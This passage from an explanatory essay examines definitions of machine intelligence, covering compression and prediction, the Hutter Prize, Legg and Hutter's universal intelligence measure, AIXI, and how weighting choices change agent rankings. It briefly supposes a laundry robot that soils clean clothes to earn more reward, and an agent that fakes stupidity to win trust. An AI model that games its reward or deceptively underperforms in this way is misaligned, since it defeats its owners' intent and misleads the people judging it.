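The loss in bits is also the size to which a predictor can compress a file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how this works with a method called *arithmetic coding*. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol. It then divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. If the predictor gave the three symbols of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining interval is 1/64 wide, and a binary number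 of about seven digits can identify it. Someone who runs the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the message from the number.

For a long file, the extra bit or so at the end is negligible, so the compressed size effectively equals the total loss. Good predictions leave a wide interval, which needs only a short code.

A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. If adding a "u" to a text makes the compressed file one bit longer, and adding an "x" makes it nine bits longer, the compressor in effect rates "u" as 2⁸ = 256 times more likely than "x". Solomonoff's ideal predictor is therefore also an ideal compressor. It needs at most ℓ more bits than any predictor that can be written down in ℓ bits, however long the file. Developers train language models to minimise this same loss, so they are also training them to compress text.

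### A prize for small files

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the use of text compression as an intelligence benchmark to a 1999 proposal by Matt Mahoney. In 2006, Marcus Hutter started the Hutter Prize, which pays people for compressing text well. The prize's web page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, calls intelligence "a slippery concept" and file sizes "hard numbers", and its FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, describes compression ratios as measures of intelligence.

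Since 2020, entrants to the Hutter Prize have had to compress the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia from March 2006 without losing any characters. The size of the decompressor counts towards the total, so nobody gains by hiding the text inside the program. This rule would also disqualify Block's lookup table. An entry must run within about 50 hours and 10 GB of memory and, as Fraser (2026) notes in *The Hutter Prize*, without a graphics processor. In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reached 110.8 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per character, 5% below the best result of 2019. The prize had by then paid out just under €30,000 of its nominal €500,000.

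The work behind these gains is mostly careful engineering. A 2026 submission, *cmix-obias*, combined 15 optimisations to make an earlier program 76% faster, and used the time saved to run a larger neural network. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the contest has had almost no influence on mainstream AI in 20 years because its rule counts the size of the decompressor. If a model is a terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text, it has to compress about 800 terabytes before it makes up for its size. The contest uses a one-gigabyte file, so the rule excludes every large language model. The essay proposes testing systems instead on changes that people make to Wikipedia *after* the systems are submitted. Size would not need to count, because the systems could not have memorised text that did not yet exist.

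Relaxing the limits changes which programs win, but it doesn't always favour pure machine learning. The Large Text Compression Benchmark uses the same Wikipedia file but allows more hardware. Tom's Hardware's *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* reports that in November 2026 the best result from a neural network alone was tufazip's 105.39 MB, which took two high-end graphics processors about a week. Twelve programs that combine a neural network with hand-built models did better, including cmix-neif 2.0, which reached 89.35 MB in two days on four ordinary processor cores.

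OpenAI ran a related contest in spring 2026, partly to find researchers to hire. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt*, a language model and its training code had to fit into 16 MB together, and the model had to train within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The model that best compressed a fixed set of web text won.

### Do better compressors do better at other things?

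These contests show that people can measure compression precisely. Whether compression has much to do with intelligence is an empirical question, and researchers began collecting evidence on it once they had language models to test.

Delétang and colleagues compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale images and recorded speech. They compared ordinary compressors, small networks that they trained only on Wikipedia, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. Each figure below is the compressed size as a share of the original.

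| | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| Small network, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Chinchilla | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

Chinchilla beat formats designed for images and audio. PNG compressed the images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC compressed the audio to 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives even better figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) This is good evidence of generality, since the model had almost certainly never trained on such data and had to learn the patterns from at most 2,048 bytes at a time. The small network learned a lot about Wikipedia but nothing transferable, and it more than doubled the size of the images.

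Chinchilla is much closer to the ideal predictor than the small network if we count only the loss. If we also count the size of the model, the small network is closer, because Chinchilla and its compressed text together take up 140 times as much space as the original text. With a million gigabytes to compress, we could ignore the size of the model, so the ranking depends on how much data we assume there is.

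In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether compression is related to other abilities. They measured how well 31 public language models compressed about 330 million characters of web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They also averaged each model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning. Models that compressed the text into fewer bits per character had higher average scores, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. A straight line predicted a model's average score to within about three percentage points, and rewording the questions changes scores by almost as much.

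This striking result holds under fairly narrow conditions. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when Huang and colleagues compared compression of code with general knowledge. They studied only *base models*, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions, and they left one family of models out of the mathematics comparison because it had apparently trained on the benchmark questions. All 31 were language models, so more parameters and training data could have improved both their compression and their benchmark scores. A program like cmix compresses Wikipedia extremely well, but would presumably do little better than chance on the 12 benchmarks.

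In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) later found that the relationship is curved for code models. They tested models on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about programs in several languages, and measured compression on code posted after the models' training data ended. Compression matched the logarithm of the score, with a correlation of −0.956. The typical error of this fit was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study covered only the tail of the curve, which is nearly straight. The relationship was noticeably weaker for any single task than for all the tasks together.

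On the curve, the same saving in bits raises a strong model's score more than a weak model's. So even if compression ranks models correctly, it may not measure how much more intelligent one model is than another. We would not know whether going from 0.6 to 0.5 bits per character is as large a gain in intelligence as going from 0.5 to 0.4.

### What a prediction score leaves out

Most people would say that a zip program can compress a novel without understanding a word of it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even a zip program is sensitive to some structure in the text, such as repeated phrases, and that what matters is which structure a compressor has found. It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but they differ in how much predictive power they gain from it, and only Brahe's kind of compression makes the heavens easier to understand.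 This seems a reasonable defence of the link between compression and understanding, but it means accepting that the size of a file cannot show what its compressor understands.

A more practical worry is that a test may mostly measure how well a predictor's built-in knowledge suits the test data. Practical approximations get much of their power from knowledge that their makers or earlier training put in. Nobody makes a useful predictor by starting from Solomonoff's weights and searching, because blind search is hopeless beyond a few dozen bits, and even the small pre-trained network that tufazip starts from takes up about 35 million bits (4.33 MB).

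There are two replies to this. First, Tufazip's original version had no pre-training and learned only from the file as it went along, yet its total was only 0.6% larger. Evidently, a well-designed network can learn almost everything it needs for that file from the file's own gigabyte of text. Second, we could treat prior knowledge as data. If we give the ideal predictor everything a language model trained on, it starts the test with the same advantage, and the comparison is fair again. But the score then measures how well a system has used its experience, which is close to what Chollet set out to measure.

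Measuring loss in bits also gives every bit the same weight, however useful it is to predict. Suppose a car's camera records a million bits per second. One predictor models the movement of leaves slightly better than its rival and saves 1%, or 10,000 bits, every second. Only the rival predicts that a child will run into the road. If the child's appearance would otherwise have been a one-in-a-thousand surprise, predicting it saves about ten bits, once. The first predictor has a far lower total loss, but we would want the car to use the rival. Lossless text compression has the same fault, because a Hutter Prize entry must reproduce every typing error and formatting code in the file. Huang and colleagues' weak correlations for mismatched text suggest that this matters in practice too. We could give more weight to the bits that matter, but which ones matter depends on what someone is trying to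 do, and Solomonoff's definition doesn't include aims.

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Ben Goertzel (2012) accepts that smarter people tend to predict better, but questions whether this still holds far above the human level. A vastly superior mind might not experience time as a line from past to future, in which case prediction might matter less to it than concepts we don't have. Goertzel also quotes Mahoney, a major contributor to the compression approach. Mahoney named evolution, humanity and the internet as systems that already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and did not think the intelligence of any of them was related to prediction.

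Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative, and the part about time is hard to assess. Mahoney's examples are more useful, though they persuade only someone who already considers evolution or the internet intelligent. Even then, humanity contains billions of predictors, and a genome arguably stores information about an animal's likely surroundings. Goertzel's complaint that the theory had produced nothing beyond toy problems was fair in 2012. Since then, systems trained mainly to predict text have become the most capable general-purpose AI, although their designers did not build them by scaling down Solomonoff's formula.

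### Predicting and acting

Solomonoff's theory covers only passive prediction, which Legg calls its main theoretical limitation. It applies to an astronomer, whose forecasts don't affect the planets, and to a small investor, whose forecasts don't affect the stock market. It doesn't cover a chess player, whose moves partly determine what happens next.

Predicting a game well is also different from playing it well. A perfect predictor of beginners' chess would expect blunders in all the right places, and if we let it play by making the move it considered most likely, it would blunder too. To play better, it would have to predict the *result* of each possible move and choose the one with the best result. This requires a preference among results, which no amount of predictive accuracy supplies. (Hutter added one to Solomonoff's predictor, and called the resulting agent AIXI.)

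Chen tries to improve the definition while keeping prediction at its core. He compares six candidate definitions and finds predictive ability the most promising because it explains a lot and can be tested, but he objects that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefits. In his *extended predictive hypothesis* (2026), he therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions, which he calls *gainability*. He also divides prediction into spontaneous and reactive, and uses the hypothesis to explain creativity, learning and planning. Chen considers it the most satisfactory definition for comparing people with machines.

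The addition deals with the chess example, since the predictor of blunders has almost no gainability. It would also rank the car that predicts the child above the one that predicts the leaves, because only the first prediction helps the passengers.

Measuring both prediction and gainability is harder because we have to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one system scores 0.9 for prediction and 0.3 for gainability, while another scores 0.6 for both. If we add the scores, the systems tie at 1.2. If we multiply them, the second system scores higher, 0.36 to 0.27. Multiplying seems more natural, because a perfect forecast that nobody can use is worth nothing, but we could defend other methods.

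How much someone benefits from a prediction also depends on their circumstances. Two fruit growers may receive the same accurate frost forecast, and the one who owns heaters will save her crop while her neighbour loses his. We would not call her more intelligent for having more equipment. To compare their ability to benefit, we would have to give both growers the same orchard, heaters and reason to care about the fruit.

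## Is intelligence the ability to achieve goals in many environments?

To compare the two fruit growers fairly, we had to give them the same circumstances and the same aim. Universal intelligence does this for every set of circumstances that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter start from one sentence, distilled from the psychologists' definitions they had collected, which says that intelligence measures how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

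The definition does not mention learning, reasoning or memory. Legg and Hutter consider such abilities implicit, because an agent without them would fail in many environments. They deliberately don't list the abilities an agent needs, since a machine might succeed by using some that no person has.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report whose authors include both Legg and Hutter, still uses the definition to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale. It uses the formula to explain what "more intelligent" would mean as the range of tasks widens, without calculating any scores.

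### From the sentence to the formula

An agent can only achieve a goal if it has one. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, so Legg and Hutter let the environment set the goal through the rewards it gives. Every agent then has the same goal in a narrow sense, which is to collect as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense the goal can be anything, because one environment may reward winning at chess and another may reward finding food.

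An agent without any goal gets no meaningful score. Legg and Hutter accept that such an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) calls it debatable whether intelligence requires goals. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* proposes a measure of the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals.

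If the interaction never ends, an agent that gets a reward of 0.9 in every round and one that gets 0.1 both end up with infinite totals. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, for example by multiplying each one by 0.95 for every round of delay. A reward of 0.7 is then worth about 0.42 if it is 10 rounds away and 0.004 if it is 100 rounds away, so the agent has little reason to plan much more than 20 rounds ahead. That is enough for noughts and crosses, but whatever the discount factor, some tasks require planning further ahead than it encourages. Each discount factor would also give a different definition of intelligence, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition.

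They therefore include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then the total reward we expect it to collect there. How much an agent gains by being patient now depends on the environment. The example is again the agent that gets 0.9 in every round and the explorer that averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then gets 1.0. If the environment halves the rewards every round, nearly all the reward comes early, and the totals are about 0.9 and 0.2. If it spreads the rewards evenly over 10,000 rounds, they are 0.9 and 0.99. Both versions count towards the score, so a good agent has to work out which one it is in.

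Legg and Hutter also require the environments to be computable. Without this restriction, most environments would have no finite description, no computer could run them, and they would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. The restriction still allows random environments because only the probabilities have to be computable, as with the sources that Solomonoff's predictor can learn. It also sets no upper limit on an environment's complexity.

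The last step is to combine the results. Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, because any fixed weight above zero would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter decide the weights by looking at the problem from the agent's side. An agent that has seen only a little of its environment has to guess which of many possible environments it is in, and most people think it sensible to bet on the simpler ones, as in the puzzle about 2, 4, 6, 8. The measure should therefore reward agents, on average, for betting that way. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight:

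Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

The weights add up to at most 1, and so do the rewards in any one environment, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. For example, an enormously complicated world could give every agent the maximum reward whatever it does. That environment would still get a tiny weight, because the weight depends on how long a description the environment needs, not on how hard it is to do well there.

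### A world with three environments

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A generalist earns 0.6 in each. A specialist earns the maximum in the most complex one and nothing in the others.

| | Environment A | Environment B | Environment C | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |
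| Specialist's reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |

The generalist's score is 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or 0.244, and the specialist's is 1/32, or 0.031. The generalist scores nearly eight times higher even though it doesn't excel at anything.

However, a specialist that scored 1 in environment A and 0 elsewhere would get 0.25 overall, narrowly beating the generalist. The formula has no bonus for breadth itself, so breadth raises the score only to the extent that the weight is spread over many environments, which depends on the reference machine.

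### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents that almost anyone would rank in the same order. Apart from agents that try to do badly, the lowest-ranked agent acts at random. It gets some reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue also does badly. It earns a very high reward in an environment of chess against some opponent, but that environment has a small weight. If the shortest program for the environment were 1,000 bits long, Deep Blue's skill at chess would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its score. In other environments, it misses patterns that a pigeon could learn. It still ranks above the random agent, because Legg and Hutter place the random agent below every other agent that isn't trying to fail.

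They rank both below a simple learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, the learner picks the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise acts at random. This method is crude, but it works at least a little in a great many environments.

Legg and Hutter describe an environment that shows what the simple learner misses. It has two actions, "up" and "down", and nothing to observe. The agent gets a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the reward halves every round, so the best policy is to alternate. The simple learner can't discover this because its table has one entry for each action and no record of the previous action. It mostly repeats whichever action has brought more reward, even though repeating brings none. It switches in only about 10% of rounds, whereas the random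 agent switches in half of them. The simple learner therefore probably does worse than the random agent in this environment, although it does better over the whole range of environments.

A learner with a longer memory bases each action on the last two rounds. It can learn that "down" is rewarded after "up" and "up" after "down", as long as it doesn't treat every new size of reward as a new situation. Once it has learned this, it alternates about 95% of the time. Legg and Hutter conclude that it is more intelligent than the simple learner, since it can learn every pattern the simple learner can, and others. We should probably treat this as a strong tendency and not a theorem, because a bigger table takes longer to fill. In the alternating environment, over 99% of the available reward is gone within ten rounds, so a slow learner loses much of it.

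The next agent up considers future rewards as well as past experience. Legg and Hutter test it on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 16 times as much as resting would in the same round. Over two rounds, climbing and then sliding yields about five times as much as resting twice. Both earlier learners mostly stay at the bottom because they consider only the next reward. This agent climbs because it adds up the next two.

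These rankings agree with common sense, so the definition passes the easiest part of Carnap's test of similarity. But the cases are easy because nearly every agent in the list is an improved version of an earlier one. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They are unsure even how well people would score. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score far below people.

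### The agent with the highest score

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, show that the sum can be rewritten as the reward in one combined environment. This combined environment picks one of the original environments at random, with its weight as its probability, and doesn't tell the agent which one it picked. An agent's Υ is its average reward in the combined environment, so the most intelligent agent is the one with the highest average reward there.

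That agent is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years before. AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to include actions and rewards. Before each move, it rules out the environments that don't fit its history and weighs the rest. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose the agent can press one button in the same three environments. The left button gives a reward of 1 in environment A, and the right button does in B and C. Pressing left gives an average reward of 0.25 and pressing right only 0.156, so AIXI presses left. An agent that pressed right would get more reward than AIXI in B and C. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI has the best average reward but does not get the highest reward in every environment.

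Now suppose there is a third button that reveals which environment the agent is in, but cuts the prize from 1 to 0.8. Looking first and then pressing the correct button is worth 0.8 × 13/32, or 0.325, so AIXI looks. If looking cut the prize to 0.5, it would be worth only 0.203, and AIXI would press the left button without looking. AIXI needs no separate setting for curiosity, because it explores when the information is worth more than the reward it gives up.

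AIXI is even less practical than Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody can compute *K*, and even if someone could, working through every possible future would take far too long. Since AIXI isn't computable, its list of possible environments also leaves out any world that contains itself or another AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory allows for such agents.

They add that to compare AIXI fairly with a trained language model, one must first give AIXI the model's training data, as with Solomonoff's predictor. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the set became broader.

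AIXI ranks first under Υ by design, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. Its first place is therefore not good evidence for the definition. Better evidence comes from a separate theorem that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where any general agent could manage this. The exceptions include environments where one reasonable mistake makes it impossible to perform well afterwards.

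### The thirteenth banknote

Legg and Hutter describe an environment of this kind. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player says "Yes", he hands over the note. If the player says "No", he keeps it. He then moves to the next note. By the thirteenth, any sensible player has worked out that "Yes" is the right answer. But the man has decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note. A dim player who still hasn't noticed the pattern might happen to say "No" and survive.

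The sensible player gave the more intelligent answer but got a worse result than the dim one. This seems to refute a definition based on success. Legg and Hutter reply that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, rather than succeeding in any one situation. Averaging over environments is supposed to capture this.

To see how, we need to include the other games that look the same for the first twelve notes. In the plain game, nobody has a gun. In another, saying "No" to the thirteenth note is fatal. If adding either gunman to the rules takes ten extra bits, each of those games has 1/1,024 of the weight of the plain one. We can compare a player who always says "Yes" with one who says "No" only to the thirteenth note.

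| | Plain game | "Yes" is fatal | "No" is fatal | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | |
| Always says "Yes" | 20 notes | 12 notes | 20 notes | 20.03 |
| Says "No" to the thirteenth | 19 notes | 19 notes | 12 notes | 19.03 |

The two gunmen nearly cancel out, and the plain game decides the matter. The player who always says "Yes" scores higher even though one of the games kills him, because nothing in the first twelve rounds could have warned him. (The formula counts his death only as the loss of eight notes, since rewards can't be negative.)

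This is a good answer, but it relies on the weights. The sensible player's choice is better on average only because the plain game has much more weight than the game in which "Yes" is fatal. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

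### When it pays to look stupid

The gunman shoots whoever says "Yes", whether or not they are clever, but another environment might punish cleverness itself. The AI researcher Richard Ngo paraphrased Legg's definition in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), describing intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In the comments, a reader named Linch asked whether the definition allowed for cases in which being smarter makes an agent worse off on average, and not just through bad luck.

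Ngo agreed that this happens in single environments, such as one where an all-powerful being penalises every smart agent. But he thought it could hardly happen across all environments unless someone had chosen a very strange set of them. Linch accepted that the all-powerful being was too contrived to matter much and offered a more realistic case. An agent that can prove it is dumb will sometimes be more trustworthy. A customer may prefer a shopkeeper who is obviously incapable of a complicated swindle, and with enough such customers, the dim shopkeeper will earn more than a sharp one. Linch found it odd to say that she must therefore be smarter on some deeper level.

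The formula partly avoids this problem because its environments react only to what an agent does, so they can punish clever thinking only if it shows in the agent's behaviour. A sharp shopkeeper who understood her customers could win their trust too, by deliberately fumbling with the change. Linch agreed that an agent able to fake stupidity convincingly would be smarter on any definition. The difficult case is when the customers can see through the act, perhaps because the shopkeeper is a program whose code they can read. The formula can't represent this case, because its environments respond only to the history of actions, observations and rewards.

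Linch's other complaint was more basic. Suppose one agent thinks a little and finds a plan worth 10, a second thinks more and finds one worth −10, and a third thinks even more and finds one worth 20. If every environment were like this, the second agent would by definition be the least intelligent, even if it ran the same algorithm as the first with more computing power. Ngo accepted that conclusion. He said that if adding more of a usually valuable trait makes an agent do worse everywhere, it has made the agent less intelligent.

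Linch wanted a definition that left it to the evidence whether smarter agents do better, which seems reasonable. If "intelligent" just means "successful in most environments", the claim that a highly intelligent machine would get its way is largely true by definition, though people who make that claim usually think they are making a prediction. We would still need evidence to tell whether more memory, longer planning or more computing power raises an agent's score.

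### Results or the thinking behind them

Ngo and Linch thought it might be more useful to define intelligence in terms of thinking than behaviour. Ngo had in mind processes such as planning and abstraction. He expected us to learn more about AI from such a definition even if it ranked every agent in the same order as a behavioural one. Linch cared mainly about cases where the two rankings would differ. Chen similarly objects that successful adaptation is a result of intelligence, not intelligence itself. According to Chen, Pei Wang thinks intelligence has more to do with how fully a system uses its knowledge and resources than with the outcome. On Wang's view, the player who gets shot was acting intelligently, and we can say so without averaging over other games.

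Legg and Hutter take the opposite side. They call intelligence the *effect* of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and they don't care how an agent produces its behaviour, even if it uses a lookup table like Block's. We can therefore apply their definition to a mind we don't understand, which is an important advantage. A list of mental processes would probably come from studying people, and it might leave out something that works better. Nobody has a satisfactory list yet. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo conceded that his definition of AGI was not very precise, and said that we don't yet understand what general intelligence is.

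Chen also thinks that definitions based on success in an environment are too broad. Tardigrades survive freezing and extreme pressure, and some viruses infect several species, but few people would call either intelligent. This objection applies to a loose reading of the definition but not to the formula. Ngo points out that Legg and Hutter treat an agent's body as part of its environment, so the agent only sends the body instructions. A tardigrade's toughness therefore adds nothing to its score. Chen worries that such definitions neglect planning for the future, but the formula doesn't, because V counts all future reward, as the playground slide example shows.

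The objection that the formula mixes ability with motivation is harder to answer. Linch mentions a child who does pattern puzzles without much interest. Chen imagines a machine that plays a puzzle game only for points and a person who gives up some points to have more fun. The formula scores what an agent does, so the child and the person lose marks for lack of motivation. Most people would say that both could have done better, and that this matters when we judge their intelligence.

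### Where does the reward belong?

Legg and Hutter anticipated the related objection that rewards don't come from the environment. When someone touches a hot stove, the pain comes from their own nervous system, so perhaps reward should be part of the agent. It may also seem unreasonable to require that the total reward from an environment never exceed 1.

They reply that giving the agent full control over its rewards would make the measure meaningless, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum reward forever, like a person taking drugs. Strictly speaking, they say, there should be three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that sets the reward based on the environment's state. The limit of 1 would then apply to the goal system and leave the universe unrestricted. They include the goal system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

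This works mathematically because an agent receives the same numbers either way. But someone has to choose the goal system, and an agent's score depends on that choice, not on what anyone wanted. Chen gives the example of a laundry robot that earns reward for cleaning dirty clothes and learns to soil clean ones so it can wash them again. In an environment that rewards each garment washed, the formula would rate this robot above one that washes only dirty clothes. That rating is arguably correct, because the robot found a clever way to reach the goal it was given, and the owner made the mistake of giving it that goal.

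### Could the real world be uncomputable?

If some physical process were uncomputable, the sum over environments would leave out the real world, the environment that matters most to us. Legg and Hutter answer that every law of standard physics is computable in their sense. Chaotic systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but they are still computable. Quantum computers solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but an ordinary computer could solve the same problems given enough time.

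Genewein and colleagues describe the computability of physics as a widely accepted conjecture and name Roger Penrose as a dissenter. Penrose has proposed that explaining consciousness may require new and possibly uncomputable physics. If he were right, Legg and Hutter would expect someone to develop a broader model of computation, and they could base a new version of the formula on it. Even without one, computable approximations to our universe would remain very accurate in most situations, so an agent with a high score should still do well in our universe. This last reply is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on whether physics is computable.

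They also argue that if someone proved an upper limit on the score of any feasible machine, and people scored above it, this would show that something uncomputable happens in human minds and that it has practical benefits. They know of no such limit.

### Does it leave out understanding?

The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The people outside would think he knew Chinese, but he wouldn't understand a word. If a system could behave perfectly without understanding anything, a measure of behaviour might miss the most important part of intelligence.

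Legg and Hutter reply that understanding either affects how well an agent performs in some well-defined situation or it doesn't. If it does, Υ already accounts for it, because the sum covers every such situation. If it doesn't, they say it has no practical importance, and they aren't sure how anyone would define it. They make the same argument about consciousness, creativity, emotion and free will, and they expect creativity, at least, to affect performance considerably.

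The first half of this reply is strong. We ordinarily find out whether a student understands fractions by giving her a problem she hasn't seen before, and Υ includes endlessly many such problems. The strength of the second half depends on what we want from a definition. Legg and Hutter say their aim is to build powerful and flexible machines, and for that purpose they can ignore a difference that never shows in behavior. Searle was asking whether the room has a mind, and someone could accept every score the formula gives without learning the answer.

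## Does the score depend on how environments are weighted?

The best policy in the banknote game depended on how much weight each version of the game had. David Wolpert and William Macready's *No Free Lunch theorem*, published in 1997, suggests that every ranking of agents depends on weights in this way. It shows that all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has the same weight.

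A simple guessing game shows how the score can depend on the weighting. A light flashes red or green three times, and two players predict each flash. Both guess red first, then one always expects the last colour to repeat and the other always expects it to change. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, both players get 1.5 flashes right on average, because the next flash is as likely to be red as green, whatever they have seen so far. Suppose instead that the two constant sequences have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six share the rest equally. The player who expects repeats then averages 1.83 and the other 1.17. If the two alternating sequences get the extra weight instead, the players' scores are swapped.

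In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for agents that act. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never return to the same state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. This is because the agent is always in a state it has never seen, and for every environment in which its next action gives a reward of 1, there is a matching environment in which the same action gives a reward of 0. Hibbard thinks our universe meets these conditions, since physics suggests that it is finite and the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating exactly.

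Legg and Hutter reply that the No Free Lunch theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight environments equally. This is correct, but it makes the choice of weights decisive. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning method needs assumptions that help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weights contain these assumptions, and the reference machine determines the weights.

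### What a different machine does to the ranking

In the world with three environments, A, B and C had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the generalist beat the specialist by 0.244 to 0.031. On another reference machine, the complexities might be 5, 3 and 2. The generalist earns 0.6 in every environment, so it still scores 0.244. But C, the specialist's one good environment, now has a weight of 1/4, so the specialist scores 0.25 and ranks higher, even though neither agent has changed its behaviour.

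The new weights also change what AIXI does. In the button game, the left button gives a reward of 1 in environment A, the right button gives a reward of 1 in B and C, and a third button reveals which environment it is but reduces the reward to 0.8.

| | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Press right | 0.156 | 0.375 |
| Look, then press the correct button | 0.325 | 0.325 |

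The original AIXI looks before it presses, but an AIXI built for the second machine presses right without looking. On the first machine, this second AIXI scores 0.156, which is lower than the score of an agent that always presses left.

Changing the machine can have an extreme effect on the score. Hibbard showed that for any environment, we can construct a machine that gives it a weight of 1/2. For chess, the machine runs the chess environment when its program is the single bit 1. It gives no result for programs that begin with one to ten 0s followed by a 1. If a program begins with eleven 0s, the machine removes them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. It can therefore still run any program, but all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001. No agent could score more than 0.501 on this machine, and Deep Blue would score about 0.5 if it won every game, whereas Legg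 and Hutter had ranked it below even their simple learner.

Hibbard's machine needs eleven more bits than an ordinary one to run any given program. This counts as a small constant under the invariance theorem, but it divides an environment's weight by 2,048.

### How to make AIXI obey any rule

Hutter himself co-wrote the most damaging analysis. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy. They discount future rewards instead of limiting their total, but scores still lie between 0 and 1. The construction has three steps:

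1. Choose any policy that a computer could follow, such as "always press left".
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call *hell*.
3. Build a reference machine that gives this environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

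Suppose AIXI expects a reward of 0.3 from following the policy. If it deviates, it expects about a 99% chance of going to hell. Even if the remaining 1% led to the maximum reward, deviating would be worth only about 0.01. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left until it expects the policy to earn less than about 0.01.

AIXI cannot discover that the threat is empty. As long as it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. It could learn more only by disobeying, which it never considers worth the risk. Leike and Hutter call weights of this kind a *dogmatic prior*. In their example, a game pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and AIXI is bound to a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per round on average, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2.

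They also describe a machine that makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. If the lifetime is 100 rounds and there are two actions, every program on this machine begins with 100 bits that specify in which rounds to swap the agent's actions. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average. Every agent gets the same score, as in the No Free Lunch theorem, even though the machine is universal.

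### Any agent can come first or last

Rigging the score of a particular agent is even easier. For an agent that always does nothing, we can define an environment where doing nothing in the first round gives a reward of 1 forever and any other first action gives a reward of 0 forever. If a reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, the idle agent scores at least 0.99, and every agent that starts by doing something scores at most 0.01. If we swap the two rewards, the idle agent scores at most 0.01. We can lower AIXI's score in the same way, because we only need to know its first action.
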